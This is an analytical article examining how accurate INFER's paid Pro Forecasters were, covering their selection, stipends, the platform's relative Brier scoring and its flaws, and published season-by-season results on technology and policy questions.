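# How accurate INFER's Pro Forecasters were on AI and technology questions

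## Who the Pro Forecasters were and how they were chosen

INFER (called Foretell until January 2022 and the RAND Forecasting Initiative from 2024) was a public website for forecasting events relevant to United States policy. Its users put probabilities on questions such as how many of China's leading chip makers would face new export controls in 2021, and the site scored their forecasts once the outcome was known. Most users were unpaid, but from April 2021 the operators paid a group called the Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom they chose each season mainly for past accuracy and activity.

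The operators reported that the Pros were more accurate than the rest of the site. The site began as a project on technology and security, which raises the question of whether a selected, paid group forecast technology better than the public did on the same site. To answer that, we first need to know how the group was formed, because INFER gave its Pros much more than a title.

### Three operators, one platform

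The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, launched the site in June 2020. CSET Foretell's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) describes it as a pilot project with an unusual way of writing questions. CSET started from a scenario, a broad picture of the world three to seven years ahead, such as a new cold war between the United States and China. It broke the scenario into trends that would point towards it, then looked for things that anyone could measure within three to 18 months, such as total US-China trade by the end of 2020. Every question on the site was about a measure of this kind.

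*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) applied the method to the AI industry, with questions on Defense Department AI contracts, machine-learning job postings and visas for workers at big technology firms. It counted about 1,000 registered forecasters in October 2020, most of them graduate students in relevant fields. So the site's early public forecasters, whom the first Pros had to beat, were already well informed.

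In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, short for INtegrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) took over its operation with Cultivate Labs, which had built the platform for CSET. Russell (2022), in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, told users that government policymakers would now define the questions, at first on subjects such as AI, advanced computing and biotechnology. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, funded the work and recommended $7,993,780 over two years. Good Ventures' grant record, *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security*, dates the award to September 2021. The grant covered two forecasting platforms, so the public site accounted for only part of it.

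RAND, the policy research organisation, took over INFER in February 2024, and Cultivate Labs stayed on to run the site with it. A notice from RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), posted that month and updated in September, announces the programme's new name. The programme formally launched under that name in September. By August 2026 only a read-only archive remained, where the RAND Forecasting Initiative said it had shut the platform down but gave no reason.

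### What a forecaster did

To forecast, a user opened a question, entered a probability between 0 and 100% and wrote a rationale, a short explanation with links to evidence. For questions about a date or quantity, the user spread the probability over several ranges. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) asks participants to return several times a month to update their forecasts, and says that only the last forecast of a day counts towards accuracy. Finally, an administrator resolved the question by recording the correct answer so that the site could score everyone. Each question's background text explained how to judge the outcome, usually using a public data source, but INFER's staff made the final decision.

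The site kept scoring a forecast even if the user never returned to it. This follows from an option described in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), which let users quit a question so that the site scored their forecasts only up to the day they quit. A user who entered 30% in March and neither updated it nor quit would still be scored on 30% in November. When the second season opened in April 2021, the site began sending users reminders to confirm or change forecasts more than 30 days old, according to CSET Foretell's *Introducing Foretell Season 02* (2021).

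The site combined all these individual forecasts into a crowd forecast, the single probability it published for each question. At first it used a plain mean. ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”* gives an example in which three people put the chance of a cancelled 2022 Olympics at 80%, 65% and 90%. Their mean is about 78%, and it changes whenever one of them updates. In 2022 INFER promised to move over time to more sophisticated methods, such as giving more weight to people with good track records. The RAND Forecasting Initiative repeated that promise in the same words in September 2024 and gave no date for a switch, so the published crowd forecasts may never have used weights.

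The mean took in everyone, Pros included, and this affects any comparison between the Pros and "the crowd". Suppose that a share *w* of the people with a forecast on some question are Pros. Write *P* for the Pros' average probability and *O* for the average of the open crowd, meaning everyone who is not a Pro. Under a plain mean the crowd forecast is

*C* = *wP* + (1 − *w*)*O*,

and therefore

*P* − *C* = (1 − *w*)(*P* − *O*).

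The crowd forecast included the Pros' own forecasts, so comparing the Pros with it understates how far they differed from the public. The larger the share of Pros on a question, the larger the understatement. For example, if half the forecasters on a question are Pros, and the Pros average 80% while the public averages 60%, the crowd forecast is 70%. The Pros then differ from the crowd forecast by 10 points but from the public by 20.

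### How INFER picked its Pros

Foretell chose its first 50 Pros in spring 2021. Pineda (2021), in *Foretell’s Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02*, gives the rule: the team looked for people who had scored highly on at least 10 scored questions in the first season and had taken part extensively. It kept a few places for outsiders who could show a high rank on another public forecasting site, such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open. (Metaculus has Pro Forecasters of its own, whom Metaculus puts to work on projects for clients, and they are a different group.)

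By November 2020, more than 500 people had accuracy scores, based on just 20 questions (Pineda, 2020, *The Making of a Top Forecaster*). Sempere (2021), who finished fifth in the first season, reported in *Forecasting Newsletter* that its final leaderboard ranked 646 people. Ten questions is a short track record, and with that many people, some will land near the top by luck. Unlike luck, skill seems to carry over into the next season. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), which used two seasons of data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, describes a growing body of research in which accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. The first cohort probably consisted mostly of skilled forecasters, with some who were lucky.

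Foretell named its Pros at the start of the season, before it could score them on that season's questions, so their later results were a real test of their forecasting. People who joined partway through are an exception. Pineda expected some Pros to drop out and offered their places to regular participants who had beaten the crowd's median accuracy on most of their scored questions. These replacements could therefore be chosen partly for their results on questions from the season in progress.

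The cohort then grew. INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022) announced a plan for 100 Pros, including 10 to 15 recruits from other sites, and a Pro-Starter Award that gave accurate and active members of the open crowd a good chance of an invitation. According to INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022), 86 people served, nearly one in ten of the site's more than 900 active forecasters. In 2021 there were 50 places, about one for every 13 people on the first leaderboard, so the larger cohort was, if anything, a little less exclusive.

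For 2023 INFER again offered up to 100 places. INFER's *2023 Pro Forecaster selections begin in December* (2022) lists the criteria as research on questions, regular updating, thoughtful commentary and performance compared with the crowd. Because accuracy was only one of the criteria, a forecaster who wrote many good rationales had a better chance than an equally accurate one who rarely commented. INFER chose 85 people. According to INFER's *How our 2023 Pro Forecasters earned their spot* (2023), half lived outside the United States, and the cohort included current and former State Department staff, graduate students, scientists and several people who were also Superforecasters for the company Good Judgment. INFER named 10 of the best performers from the previous season Pro All Stars and paid them slightly more. The same announcement gives the programme's start as 2022, but it began in 2021.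 Under RAND the cohort shrank back to 50, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024).

People could also apply to become Pros without a forecasting record. For the 2023 season, INFER invited applications from people with experience in synthetic biology, AI or other specialties. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster* kept this route open to practitioners, researchers and graduate students in the initiative's priority topics, alongside a route for people who had ranked in the top 50 on a similar site. Only a few places a season went to such applicants, but they make the Pros' accuracy on technology questions harder to interpret, because a chip specialist may beat the public on chip questions through knowledge of the field rather than general forecasting skill. Often the same person had both. Lennart Heim, the subject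 of RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, started out on Foretell, became a Pro through his accurate record, and did research at RAND on the computing power behind advanced AI.

### Pay and duties

Pro Forecasters earned $200 a month from the start. The first cohort had to work at least 10 hours a month. From 2022 the requirement was 8 to 10 hours, or $20 to $25 an hour. Sempere calculated that 50 people at this rate would cost $120,000 a year, which he ranked among the largest budgets for rewarding forecasters at the time. The 2021 season lasted nine months, so it would have cost at most $90,000.

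Pros earned the $200 for each month they completed, however accurate that month's forecasts were, and kept their status for the season by meeting the monthly commitment. Accuracy still mattered for reputation, and in 2023 an accurate and active previous season could earn a Pro an All Star place, which paid slightly more. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* lists the duties for the 2025 season: forecasting every week if possible and at least every two weeks, writing careful rationales, and covering questions for which the operators needed data, especially those that had drawn little activity or would close soon. Because of this last duty, Pros could not choose their questions freely, whereas members of the open crowd could stay with the subjects they knew.

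Pros also got help that other users did not. The 2021 cohort went through a curriculum in probabilistic thinking. In 2022 some Pros took a trial class in open-source research methods, and the whole cohort could attend closed sessions with government officials and with INFER's AI specialist, Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California. By 2023 INFER had split the Pros into small teams and assigned each team its own questions. Teammates tested one another's assumptions and shared news. Later cohorts also had a private Discord server.

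### Why a gap in scores is not a measure of skill

Pros therefore differed from the open crowd in four ways. They had better records, received a stipend, updated more often, and shared information with other strong forecasters. Each of these differences could lower a forecaster's error on its own.

There is good evidence for choosing forecasters by their past skill. It includes the work of Himmelstein and colleagues and *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), which compared prediction markets with polls that ask forecasters for probabilities. The paper found that elite forecasters had an advantage in both systems, and it advises managers to move towards small, select crowds. But this evidence is about elite forecasters in general, so it doesn't show how much of the gap on INFER came from selection.

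Pros differed most visibly from other users in how often they forecast. In 2021 they made 45% of all forecasts on the site. In 2022, according to INFER's December figures, they made nearly 20,000 of some 33,000, or about 230 per Pro and 16 per other active user. Some of that gap comes from Pros covering more questions rather than updating each one more often, and the totals don't separate the two. Still, a group required to update every week or two will have fewer outdated forecasts than a group that isn't, and outdated forecasts hurt scores. INFER observed that the most accurate forecasters update more often than average. Updating may make people more accurate, or the people who care most may both update more and forecast better.

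Pay probably helped mainly by getting the Pros to spend more time forecasting. On shared information, ARLIS cites research funded by the US intelligence community in which the best forecasters became even more accurate when they collaborated. If that is right, the same 50 people would have done worse working alone and unpaid than they did as Pros.

To separate these causes, INFER could have paid a random half of the people who qualified, or put some Pros in teams and left others on their own. It gave the whole package, including the stipend and the teams, to the people with the best records, so a lower error among Pros is evidence for the selection and the package combined. That may be enough for an agency that wants to copy the whole programme. It is much weaker evidence that an agency could pick the top forecasters from a leaderboard and get the same accuracy without the stipend and the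 teams.

The two groups were also not sharply separated. The open crowd had teams too, and 43% of all forecasters belonged to one in 2024. INFER occasionally ran challenges with cash rewards for other users, and paid some of them small sums to recruit and lead teams. The Pros' rationales appeared on the public question pages under a special badge, and Pineda urged everyone else to look at how the Pros approached a question. Any member of the open crowd who moved their forecast towards the Pros' narrowed the gap between the groups, even if the Pros' own judgement was much better.

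## How INFER scored a forecaster against the crowd

INFER's main measure of accuracy was the relative Brier score, which it also called the accuracy score or net Brier points in 2022. The score is calculated by subtracting a baseline that represents the crowd's error from the forecaster's error on each question, then adding up the differences. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the baseline. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archived leaderboards, one for each season and one for all time, rank forecasters by this score.

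### From one day's forecast to a season's total

The calculation starts with the Brier score, the squared error of a forecast. For a yes-or-no question, INFER adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", which are equal, so a forecast of probability *p* scores 2(1 − *p*)² if the event happens and 2*p*² if it does not. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way, while a forecast of 20% scores 1.28 if the event happens and 0.08 if it does not. When a question has more than two possible answers, INFER adds the squared errors on all of them. A forecaster who gives three ranges probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% scores 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.86 if the second range turns out to be correct.

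The site worked out this score for every day on which a person had a forecast, carrying the last one forward until the person changed it. It then subtracted that day's baseline, added up the daily differences and divided the sum by the number of days the question was open. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, write the result as

*R* = 1/(*t*₂ − *t*₀) × ∫ [*B*(*p*(*t*)) − *B*(*c*(*t*))] d*t*, with the integral running from *t*₁ to *t*₂.

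The question opens at *t*₀, the forecaster joins at *t*₁ and the question ends at *t*₂. *B* is the Brier score, *p*(*t*) is the forecaster's probability at time *t*, and *c*(*t*) is the crowd's. Because the site kept only one forecast a day, the integral is in practice a sum over days. Sempere and Lawsen use a Brier scale from 0 to 1, so doubling their scores puts them on INFER's scale.

Suppose a question stays open for 100 days. A forecaster joins on day 41 and beats the baseline by 0.10 on each of the remaining 60 days. Her daily differences add up to −6, and dividing by 100 gives a score of −0.06. With the same advantage from the first day, she would have scored −0.10. Her season total is the sum of her scores on all the questions she forecast.

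### What "the crowd" meant

The formula above uses the Brier score of the crowd forecast as its baseline, but descriptions of the platform differ on this, and the baseline may instead have been the mean or median of the individual forecasters' scores. Whether someone beat the crowd can depend on which baseline was used. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 10%, 30% and 80%, so the crowd forecast is 40%, and a fourth person says 35%. The table compares her score with each possible baseline. For simplicity, the baselines exclude her own forecast.

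| | Event does not happen | Event happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth person (35%) | 0.245 | 0.845 |
| Mean individual score | 0.493 | 0.893 |
| Crowd forecast's score (40%) | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| Median individual score | 0.180 | 0.980 |

If the event does not happen, she beats the mean individual score and the crowd forecast but loses to the median individual. If it happens, she beats the mean and the median but loses to the crowd forecast.

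The crowd forecast's score is never worse than the mean individual score. The gap is twice the variance of the forecasts, or 0.173 here, so averaging helps most when people disagree. Sempere and Lawsen prove that if the mean individual score is the baseline, someone who knows nothing can collect points by copying the crowd forecast on every question. The median can fall above, between or below these two scores.

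The best evidence suggests that INFER compared a forecaster's Brier score with the median individual score. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) describes the accuracy score of Cultivate Labs, which built INFER's platform. Schuler and his colleagues had run tournaments on two Cultivate sites in autumn 2019 and calculated the score on their own data to understand how it worked. Their formula subtracts the median of all the individual Brier scores for the day. Sempere and Lawsen's paper is less consistent. Its main formula subtracts the crowd forecast's score, but elsewhere it subtracts the mean individual score.

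Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, wrote in a forum comment that a forecaster who skips a question gets "effectively the median score", which agrees with Schuler and colleagues. He also wrote that copying the crowd gives the same result as skipping the question. Both can be true if a site publishes the median forecast as its crowd forecast, because the median forecast on a yes-or-no question gets the median score. But INFER published a mean. In the example above, someone who copied it would have scored 0.14 worse than the median individual if the event did not happen, and 0.26 better if it did.

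INFER told its users only that the score compared them with the crowd, and referred them to a help article for the calculation. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's records, one forecaster finished 2024 almost level with the baseline, at +0.024, and ranked 86th out of 167. With a median baseline, a score near zero would tend to rank near the middle, as this one did. The crowd forecast usually beats most of the people in it, so if it had been the baseline, a score near zero should have ranked higher. One person's season can't establish which baseline INFER used, but this result is consistent with the formula that Schuler and colleagues give.

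A negative score therefore most likely means the forecaster beat the typical participant, who may have been another Pro on some questions. Beating the crowd forecast is usually harder. An agency that already has the crowd forecast would want to know whether the Pros improve on it, and a score against the median individual can't show that.

The Pros' results as a group are even harder to interpret. For 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative charted the "Pro team" relative Brier score as a running total that changed each time a question resolved, but it did not explain how it turned 50 people's forecasts into one score. INFER's guidance on ordinary teams gives no formula either. It mentions team rankings and a page where members could compare their team's "aggregate consensus" with the crowd forecast.

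A team's score could be the average of its members' scores or the score of their combined forecast. If the three people in the example formed a team and the event did not happen, their average score would be 0.493, but their combined forecast would score 0.320. If INFER scored the Pros' combined forecast against the median individual, even a random group of users would often win that comparison, because averaging their forecasts cancels some of their errors.

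### What adding up the scores does

Adding up scores rewards activity as well as accuracy. Schuler and colleagues illustrate this with a question that lasts two days and resolves as "yes". If two people forecast 75%, one from the first day and one from the second, the early forecaster gets −0.5 and the late one −0.25, where lower is better. If they both forecast 25% instead, the early forecaster gets +0.5 and the late one +0.25. Schuler and colleagues consider this larger penalty unfair, because the early forecaster had less information. They proposed a replacement that counts late errors more heavily and gives people the maximum error of 2 for each day without a forecast.

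Over a season the effect can be large. For example, two people might both beat the baseline by an average of 0.05 a day. One forecasts on 20 questions and is present for half of each, for a total of −0.5. The other forecasts on 60 questions and is present for 90% of each, for a total of −2.7. The second total is more than five times as good, although their average daily accuracy is the same.

Frequent updating adds no scored days, but it can lower the error on each one. Suppose two people give an event a 30% chance of happening within a year, and it never happens. One leaves the forecast at 30% and averages a Brier score of 0.18. The other lowers it steadily to zero over the year and averages 0.06. The updated forecast is better for anyone reading the site late in the year, so the score is right to reward it. But the two people began with the same judgement and differed only in how much attention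 they gave the question, and INFER required that attention of its Pros.

Questions on which everyone agrees add almost nothing to a forecaster's total. If the baseline is the score of a single forecast *c* and the true probability is *q*, someone who reports *q* can expect to beat the baseline by 2(*q* − *c*)² a day. When the crowd says 40% and the true probability is 60%, the expected gain is 0.08 a day. When the crowd says 3% and the true probability is 1%, it is 0.0008, a hundredth as much, even if the question is about nuclear war and the difference matters a great deal to a government.

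Individual records show the same pattern. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists one forecaster's scores on six questions, including −0.0001 on deadly clashes between China and India and −0.002 on Vladimir Putin leaving office. The forecaster's score of +0.065 on a pause in fighting between Israel and Hamas outweighed the other five combined.

One bad forecast can account for most of a forecaster's total. Another forecaster in the records of the RAND Forecasting Initiative got +1.646 on whether the United States would strike Iran before 1 August 2025. That question made up 92% of the person's total over the four questions listed, while one on Nvidia's market value contributed −0.001. To score that badly, the forecaster must have put the chance of a strike below about 10% for most of the question while the baseline reflected a forecast well above 50%. A season's total may therefore depend on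 a few surprising questions, even when dozens have resolved.

Ranking forecasters by their average score gives those with a good record a reason to avoid questions that might lower their average. Sempere and Lawsen accept that adding up relative scores, as Foretell did, removes this problem. Roesch defended the system on similar grounds, arguing that it encourages people to forecast where they can improve the crowd's estimate, doesn't force them to answer every question, and rewards those who are right early.

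Roesch later conceded that there were "edge cases" in question selection, but said that getting people to forecast at all was a "much, much bigger problem". He thought that raising participation would improve the crowd's accuracy more than perfecting the incentives would. That is a reasonable priority for someone running a forecasting site, since a question with few forecasts is of little use, but it doesn't make the totals a fair comparison between the Pros and the open crowd. Roesch was answering an earlier post about forecasting incentives, and his comments do not address the proof in Sempere and Lawsen's paper.

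### Why an honest forecast did not always score best

A scoring rule is proper if people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score on its own is proper, but Sempere and Lawsen prove that the version on Foretell, Good Judgment Open and other Cultivate Labs sites is not, because it divides by the number of days a question was open. If an event happens early, the question closes early, and the few days before the event make up the whole score. If the event never happens, those same days are a small part of the score for a much longer question.

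In one example, a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question will stay open for 52 weeks before it resolves as "no". The forecaster enters a probability *p* for the first two weeks and 0% after that.

If the event happens, the two weeks are the entire question, and the score on Sempere and Lawsen's scale is (1 − *p*)². If it does not, the forecaster has an error of *p*² for two weeks out of 52 and no error for the other 50, which gives (2/52)*p*². Weighting these results by their probabilities, the expected score is

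*E*(*p*) = 0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*p*².

The expected score is lowest where its derivative is zero, so 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.0346*p* and *p* = 0.1/0.1346, or about 74%. Lower scores are better, and an honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.081, about three times the 0.026 for a forecast of 74%. Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, because the forecaster has little or no control over the baseline.

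More generally, suppose the forecaster gives the event a probability *q* of happening at the end of an initial period that lasts a fraction *f* of the question's full length. The best forecast to enter is then *q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*). For a 1% chance on the first day of a two-year question, this is about 88%. Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% because they put the 1% into their formula as 1 instead of 0.01.

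This problem can affect questions of the form "Will X happen before date Y?" because they can resolve as "yes" on any day but as "no" only at the deadline. The questions about Iran and Putin took this form. A question about total trade in 2020 avoids the problem because it ends at the same time whatever the answer.

Forecasters gain more from exaggerating when more of the risk comes early. If an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and no chance afterwards, the forecast with the best expected score is 75% rather than 60%, and it lowers the expected error by about 11%. Sempere and Lawsen also try an event with the same 25% chance each day over a few days. Moving the forecasts further from 50% then improves the expected score by only about 6%. Large distortions like the one in their proof occur only when the risk is concentrated in a short period at the start of a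 long question.

A site can fix the rule by dividing by the question's planned length. A question that ends after a tenth of its planned time then counts for a tenth as much as one that runs to the end, and honest forecasts score best again. But people who correctly predict an early event get fewer points for it, which Sempere and Lawsen say has confused new users of Metaculus. INFER did not mention such a change in its 2022 or 2024 guidance to users.

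It is unclear how many forecasters took advantage of the rule. Sempere and Lawsen point to a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early forecasts were too high. They doubt that anyone inflated them deliberately, and a single question could start high for other reasons. They found more direct evidence on Foretell, under a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. Someone in the top 1% of the site's forecasters wrote, "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points". The question could not resolve negatively for years, and the forecaster did not expect to care about Foretell by then. Because INFER chose its Pros largely by these scores, it may have picked some people partly for high early forecasts that happened to come true.

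## What the published results show, season by season

INFER published a final total for its Pros only once, for 2022. For the other seasons, it and its successor published a general statement, a figure from before the season ended, or a chart. The only totals for 2021 come from Samotsvety, a forecasting group that reports the site's team scores on its own web page. Samotsvety's three-person team, which included Sempere, won both of Foretell's seasons. The table gives relative Brier scores, so a negative total means the Pros beat the baseline.

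| Season | Overall result for the Pros | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | More accurate than the crowd, no total | INFER, February 2022 |
| 2021 | +0.064 | Samotsvety, September 2022 |
| 2021 | −0.267 | Samotsvety, later version |
| 2022 | −0.779, interim | INFER, December 2022 |
| 2022 | −1.04, final | INFER, March 2023 |
| 2023 | "Improved" by 0.447, no total | INFER, December 2023 |
| 2024 | Chart of a falling score, no total | RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2024 |
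| 2025 | None found | |

### A 2021 total that changed sign

In February 2022, INFER reported that the Pros had been more accurate in 2021 than "the broader Foretell crowd." It published the scores only as an image of a table.

Seven months later, Samotsvety (2022) listed the "2021 Pro Forecasters" at +0.064, slightly worse than the baseline. It listed its own team at −2.43 and the second-best team at −1.039. Samotsvety later changed the scores to −0.267 for the Pros, −3.259 for itself and −0.889 for the second-best team, without explaining why.

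The most likely cause is that some questions resolved late. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's records include a question about visas for workers at big technology firms, which covered the year from autumn 2021. The site scored it on 22 December 2022, after the first version of Samotsvety's page appeared. One forecaster scored +0.589 on that question alone, while the Pros' total changed by only 0.331. The records don't show which season the question counted towards, so it is only a possible cause.

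Two other details fit this explanation. Individual totals for 2021 also changed. Molly Hickman, a member of Samotsvety, went from −1.684 and second place to −1.624 and fourth. The 2020 totals were the same in both versions. A change in the scoring formula would probably have altered those too, unless Samotsvety never rechecked them.

INFER's statement in February and the score of +0.064 in September can both be true. INFER seems to have compared the Pros with other users, while the leaderboard compares everyone with the baseline, and many users did far worse than the baseline. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's records, one person finished 2021 at +1.317 and still ranked above 69 others. If other users averaged +0.5, for example, Pros at +0.064 would have been well ahead of them and slightly behind the baseline.

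Even on the later figures, the Pros were far behind the best teams. Samotsvety's total was 12 times theirs, and the second-best team's was more than three times theirs. Luck usually helps the winner among many teams, but Samotsvety had also won in 2020, with −0.912 against −0.062 for the next team, so luck is unlikely to explain much of its lead. The ratio of 12 does exaggerate the difference in skill, because a large group's results tend to average out, so three people can differ from the baseline more easily than 50 can. Still, the result suggests that the Pros were a broad group of good forecasters rather than the best on the site, and that a much smaller team could do better.

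### The one final total, for 2022

In its end-of-year post, dated 21 December 2022, INFER reported a total score of −0.779 for the Pro team and called this "significantly more accurate forecasting than the site average", but did not mention a statistical test. Many questions closed at the end of that month, and INFER was still tallying scores through January (INFER, 2023). By March the total was −1.04, so a quarter of it came from questions scored after the December post.

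That total put the Pros second among the teams. Samotsvety probably won again, since it reported being in first place during the season.

INFER also pointed out that three of the ten most accurate forecasters were Pros, including the winner, who used the name Cassandra. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The site ranked 450 people that season, and if all 86 Pros were among them, they made up 19% of the list. By chance alone, about two Pros would be expected in the top ten, and there would be three or more nearly 30% of the time. The Pros were also far more active than other users, which makes very good and very bad total scores more likely.

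### 2023 to 2025

The only published figure for 2023 is in INFER's *Looking back* (2023), posted on 18 December, which reports that the Pro team "improved their relative brier score by 0.447 net brier points" over the season. INFER had announced a new leaderboard for 2023, so the Pros started from zero, and the improvement may be their total relative Brier score at that date, −0.447. INFER had not yet scored the questions that closed at the end of the year.

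The RAND Forecasting Initiative wrote that in 2024 the Pros had "outperformed the crowd consistently" and included a chart of their score, but it gave no number in the text. Its awards for the season's top performers, announced in *RFI's Best Forecasters of 2024* (2025), went to individuals.

There appears to be no published result for the 2025 Pros. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's site had the data for one, since its records show that it was still scoring questions in October 2025. RAND's *Hear from Pro Forecasters* credits the Pros with improving the accuracy of its forecasts but gives no figure. The initiative's archive lists individual standings but not team totals.

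### A falling line does not show learning

INFER also claimed that its Pros got better during the season. In March 2023 it published a chart titled "Pro Forecaster Accuracy Improvement During 2022 Season" and linked it to Philip Tetlock's research on how forecasters improve, especially in teams. INFER said the 0.447 points for 2023 also showed "a bump in accuracy."

But a season's relative Brier score is a running total. The 2022 chart probably showed that total, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's 2024 chart did, given that the Pros' score went from −0.779 to −1.04 as the last questions were added.

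A running total falls whenever the team beats the baseline, whether or not the team is improving. A team that beats the baseline by 0.01 on each of 100 questions would have a total of −0.10 after ten questions, −0.50 after 50 and −1.00 at the end, although its advantage never changed. The total would keep falling even if the team got worse, as long as it still beat the baseline. With an advantage of 0.015 on the first 50 questions and 0.005 on the rest, the total would be −0.75 after 50 questions and −1.00 at the end.

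If the Pros were learning, the line should get steeper, because they would gain more per question late in the season than early on. But a steeper line could also come from late questions on which people disagreed more. INFER didn't publish averages for the two halves of a season.

The totals can be used to compare the two years roughly. The Pros forecast on 233 questions in 2022, so their total of −1.04 works out to about −0.0045 a question. If the 0.447 points were their total for 2023, dividing by that year's 115 questions gives −0.0039. These figures show no sign of a growing advantage, though INFER may have counted questions differently in the two years, and the second total was not final. The Pros may still have learned from their training and their teammates.

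According to the caption of the 2024 chart, the downward trend reflects "consistent outperformance", which is a more modest claim. A running total can support it if the line falls in many small steps rather than a few large ones.

### How large the advantage may have been

An average advantage of 0.0045 is very small on a scale that runs from 0 to 2. For example, if an event does not happen, a baseline forecast of 30% scores 0.18, and a forecast of about 29.6% beats it by 0.0045.

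This is probably an underestimate, because some of the 233 questions may not have counted towards the 2022 total. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive lists 409 questions published and 298 scored over seven seasons. The operators' figures for 2022, 2023 and 2024 alone add up to 472, so the two sets of counts can't be on the same basis. The operators may have counted questions that stayed open across two seasons twice, and each round of a monthly question separately. An average season in the archive has about 43 scored questions. If the Pros earned their −1.04 on 43 questions, their average advantage was 0.024, and the forecaster in the example would have said 28% instead of 30%.

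These calculations treat the team's score as a plain sum over questions. INFER may instead have averaged its members' season totals, in which case the Pros' average advantage per question answered would depend on how many questions the typical Pro answered. If the typical Pro answered 60, the advantage would be 0.017 per question. Any per-question average also includes questions on which everyone agreed and nobody could gain much, so the Pros may have had a larger advantage on questions where forecasters disagreed.

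The operators' posts don't give a margin of error for any Pro total, and nobody can calculate one without the team's score on each question. If the scores on 233 questions are independent and have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of their sum is *s*√233, or about 15*s*. A total of −1.04 is at least two standard errors below zero only if *s* is about 0.034 or less.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's record for one forecaster includes six scores from late 2022, which range from −0.073 to +0.069 and have a standard deviation of about 0.05. A team's scores should vary less than one person's, because some of its members' errors cancel out, so the Pros' total may well pass the test. But scores on related questions tend to be good or bad together, which makes the real uncertainty larger than the formula gives. Two of the six scores, for example, are for questions about Russia that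 covered almost the same month.

### A crowd that included many Pros

The Pros made 21,225 forecasts in 2022, and the whole site had a little over 33,000 when INFER counted them in December. The Pros therefore made between 60% and 64% of the site's forecasts, so much of the activity in "the crowd" was their own.

Pros probably made up a smaller share of the people behind a crowd forecast than of the forecasts submitted, because the average counts each person once, however often they update. If Pros made twice as many forecasts per question as other people, 62% of the forecasts would come from 45% of the people on a typical question. INFER did not publish the actual share of people.

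Whichever baseline INFER used, including the Pros in it makes their advantage over the public look smaller than it was:

- With the mean individual score as the baseline, the measured advantage is the true one multiplied by the public's share of the forecasters. If 45% are Pros, the true advantage is 1.8 times the measured one.
- With the median individual score, which INFER most likely used, there is no simple formula. Adding many accurate people to a crowd lowers its median error, so each Pro is partly competing with other Pros. If Pros were a majority on some question and all of them beat the public, the median forecaster would be a Pro, and a typical Pro would score close to zero.
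- With the crowd forecast's score, the measured advantage can disappear altogether. Suppose that Pros and the public are equally numerous and that neither of two events happens. The Pros all say 10% for one and 50% for the other, and the public says 50% and 20%. The Pros' errors add up to 0.52 and the public's to 0.58, so the Pros are better. But the crowd forecasts are 30% and 35%, which score 0.425 in total and beat both groups.

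INFER's method for scoring teams could have had the opposite effect. If it compared the score of the Pros' combined forecast with the mean individual score, and individual Pros' forecasts typically differed from the group's mean by five percentage points, averaging alone would have improved their score by 0.005 per question, about as much as the 0.0045 advantage calculated above. If the baseline was the median individual score, the gain could be larger, smaller or absent. The published figures therefore don't show whether the true advantage over the public was larger or smaller than the totals imply.

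### Why the results still favour the Pros

INFER chose most of its Pros before each season began, rather than picking that season's winners afterwards. People who had only been lucky in one season would, on average, have matched the baseline in the next. A cohort of only such people would have finished close to zero, above it about as often as below.

The latest published results favour the Pros in all four seasons from 2021 to 2024. If each season had been a coin toss, four favourable results in a row would happen one time in 16. That is suggestive, but the calculation assumes that the operators would also have published a bad result. The Pros' total for 2021 was also still unfavourable in September 2022.

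The 2021 comparison may also have included forecasts that were used to select the Pros. When INFER described the Pros' performance that year, it mentioned a question about whether the government would restrict a work programme for foreign science graduates by 17 July 2020. Foretell did not select any Pros until spring 2021. If INFER's table included that question, part of the Pros' advantage came from the forecasts that got them selected.

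For later seasons, outsiders could still run a better test than the operators published. The archive preserves each forecaster's total for every season under a username, so anyone with a list of the Pros in each cohort could compare the Pros' totals in the following season with those of non-Pros who had similar records.

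## The record on AI, semiconductor and other technology questions

The season totals combine technology questions with those on elections, wars and everything else on the site. INFER separated the Pros' results by topic only once, for 2021. It reported that some of their largest margins over the crowd that year were on "China & Tech" and "Tech & International Relations," but it gave the margins only in the image that showed the overall scores.

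INFER's two examples were the questions about a work programme for foreign science graduates and about new export controls on China's leading chip makers. Both depended on decisions by US officials, so forecasters needed to follow immigration and trade policy but did not have to predict what AI systems would be able to do.

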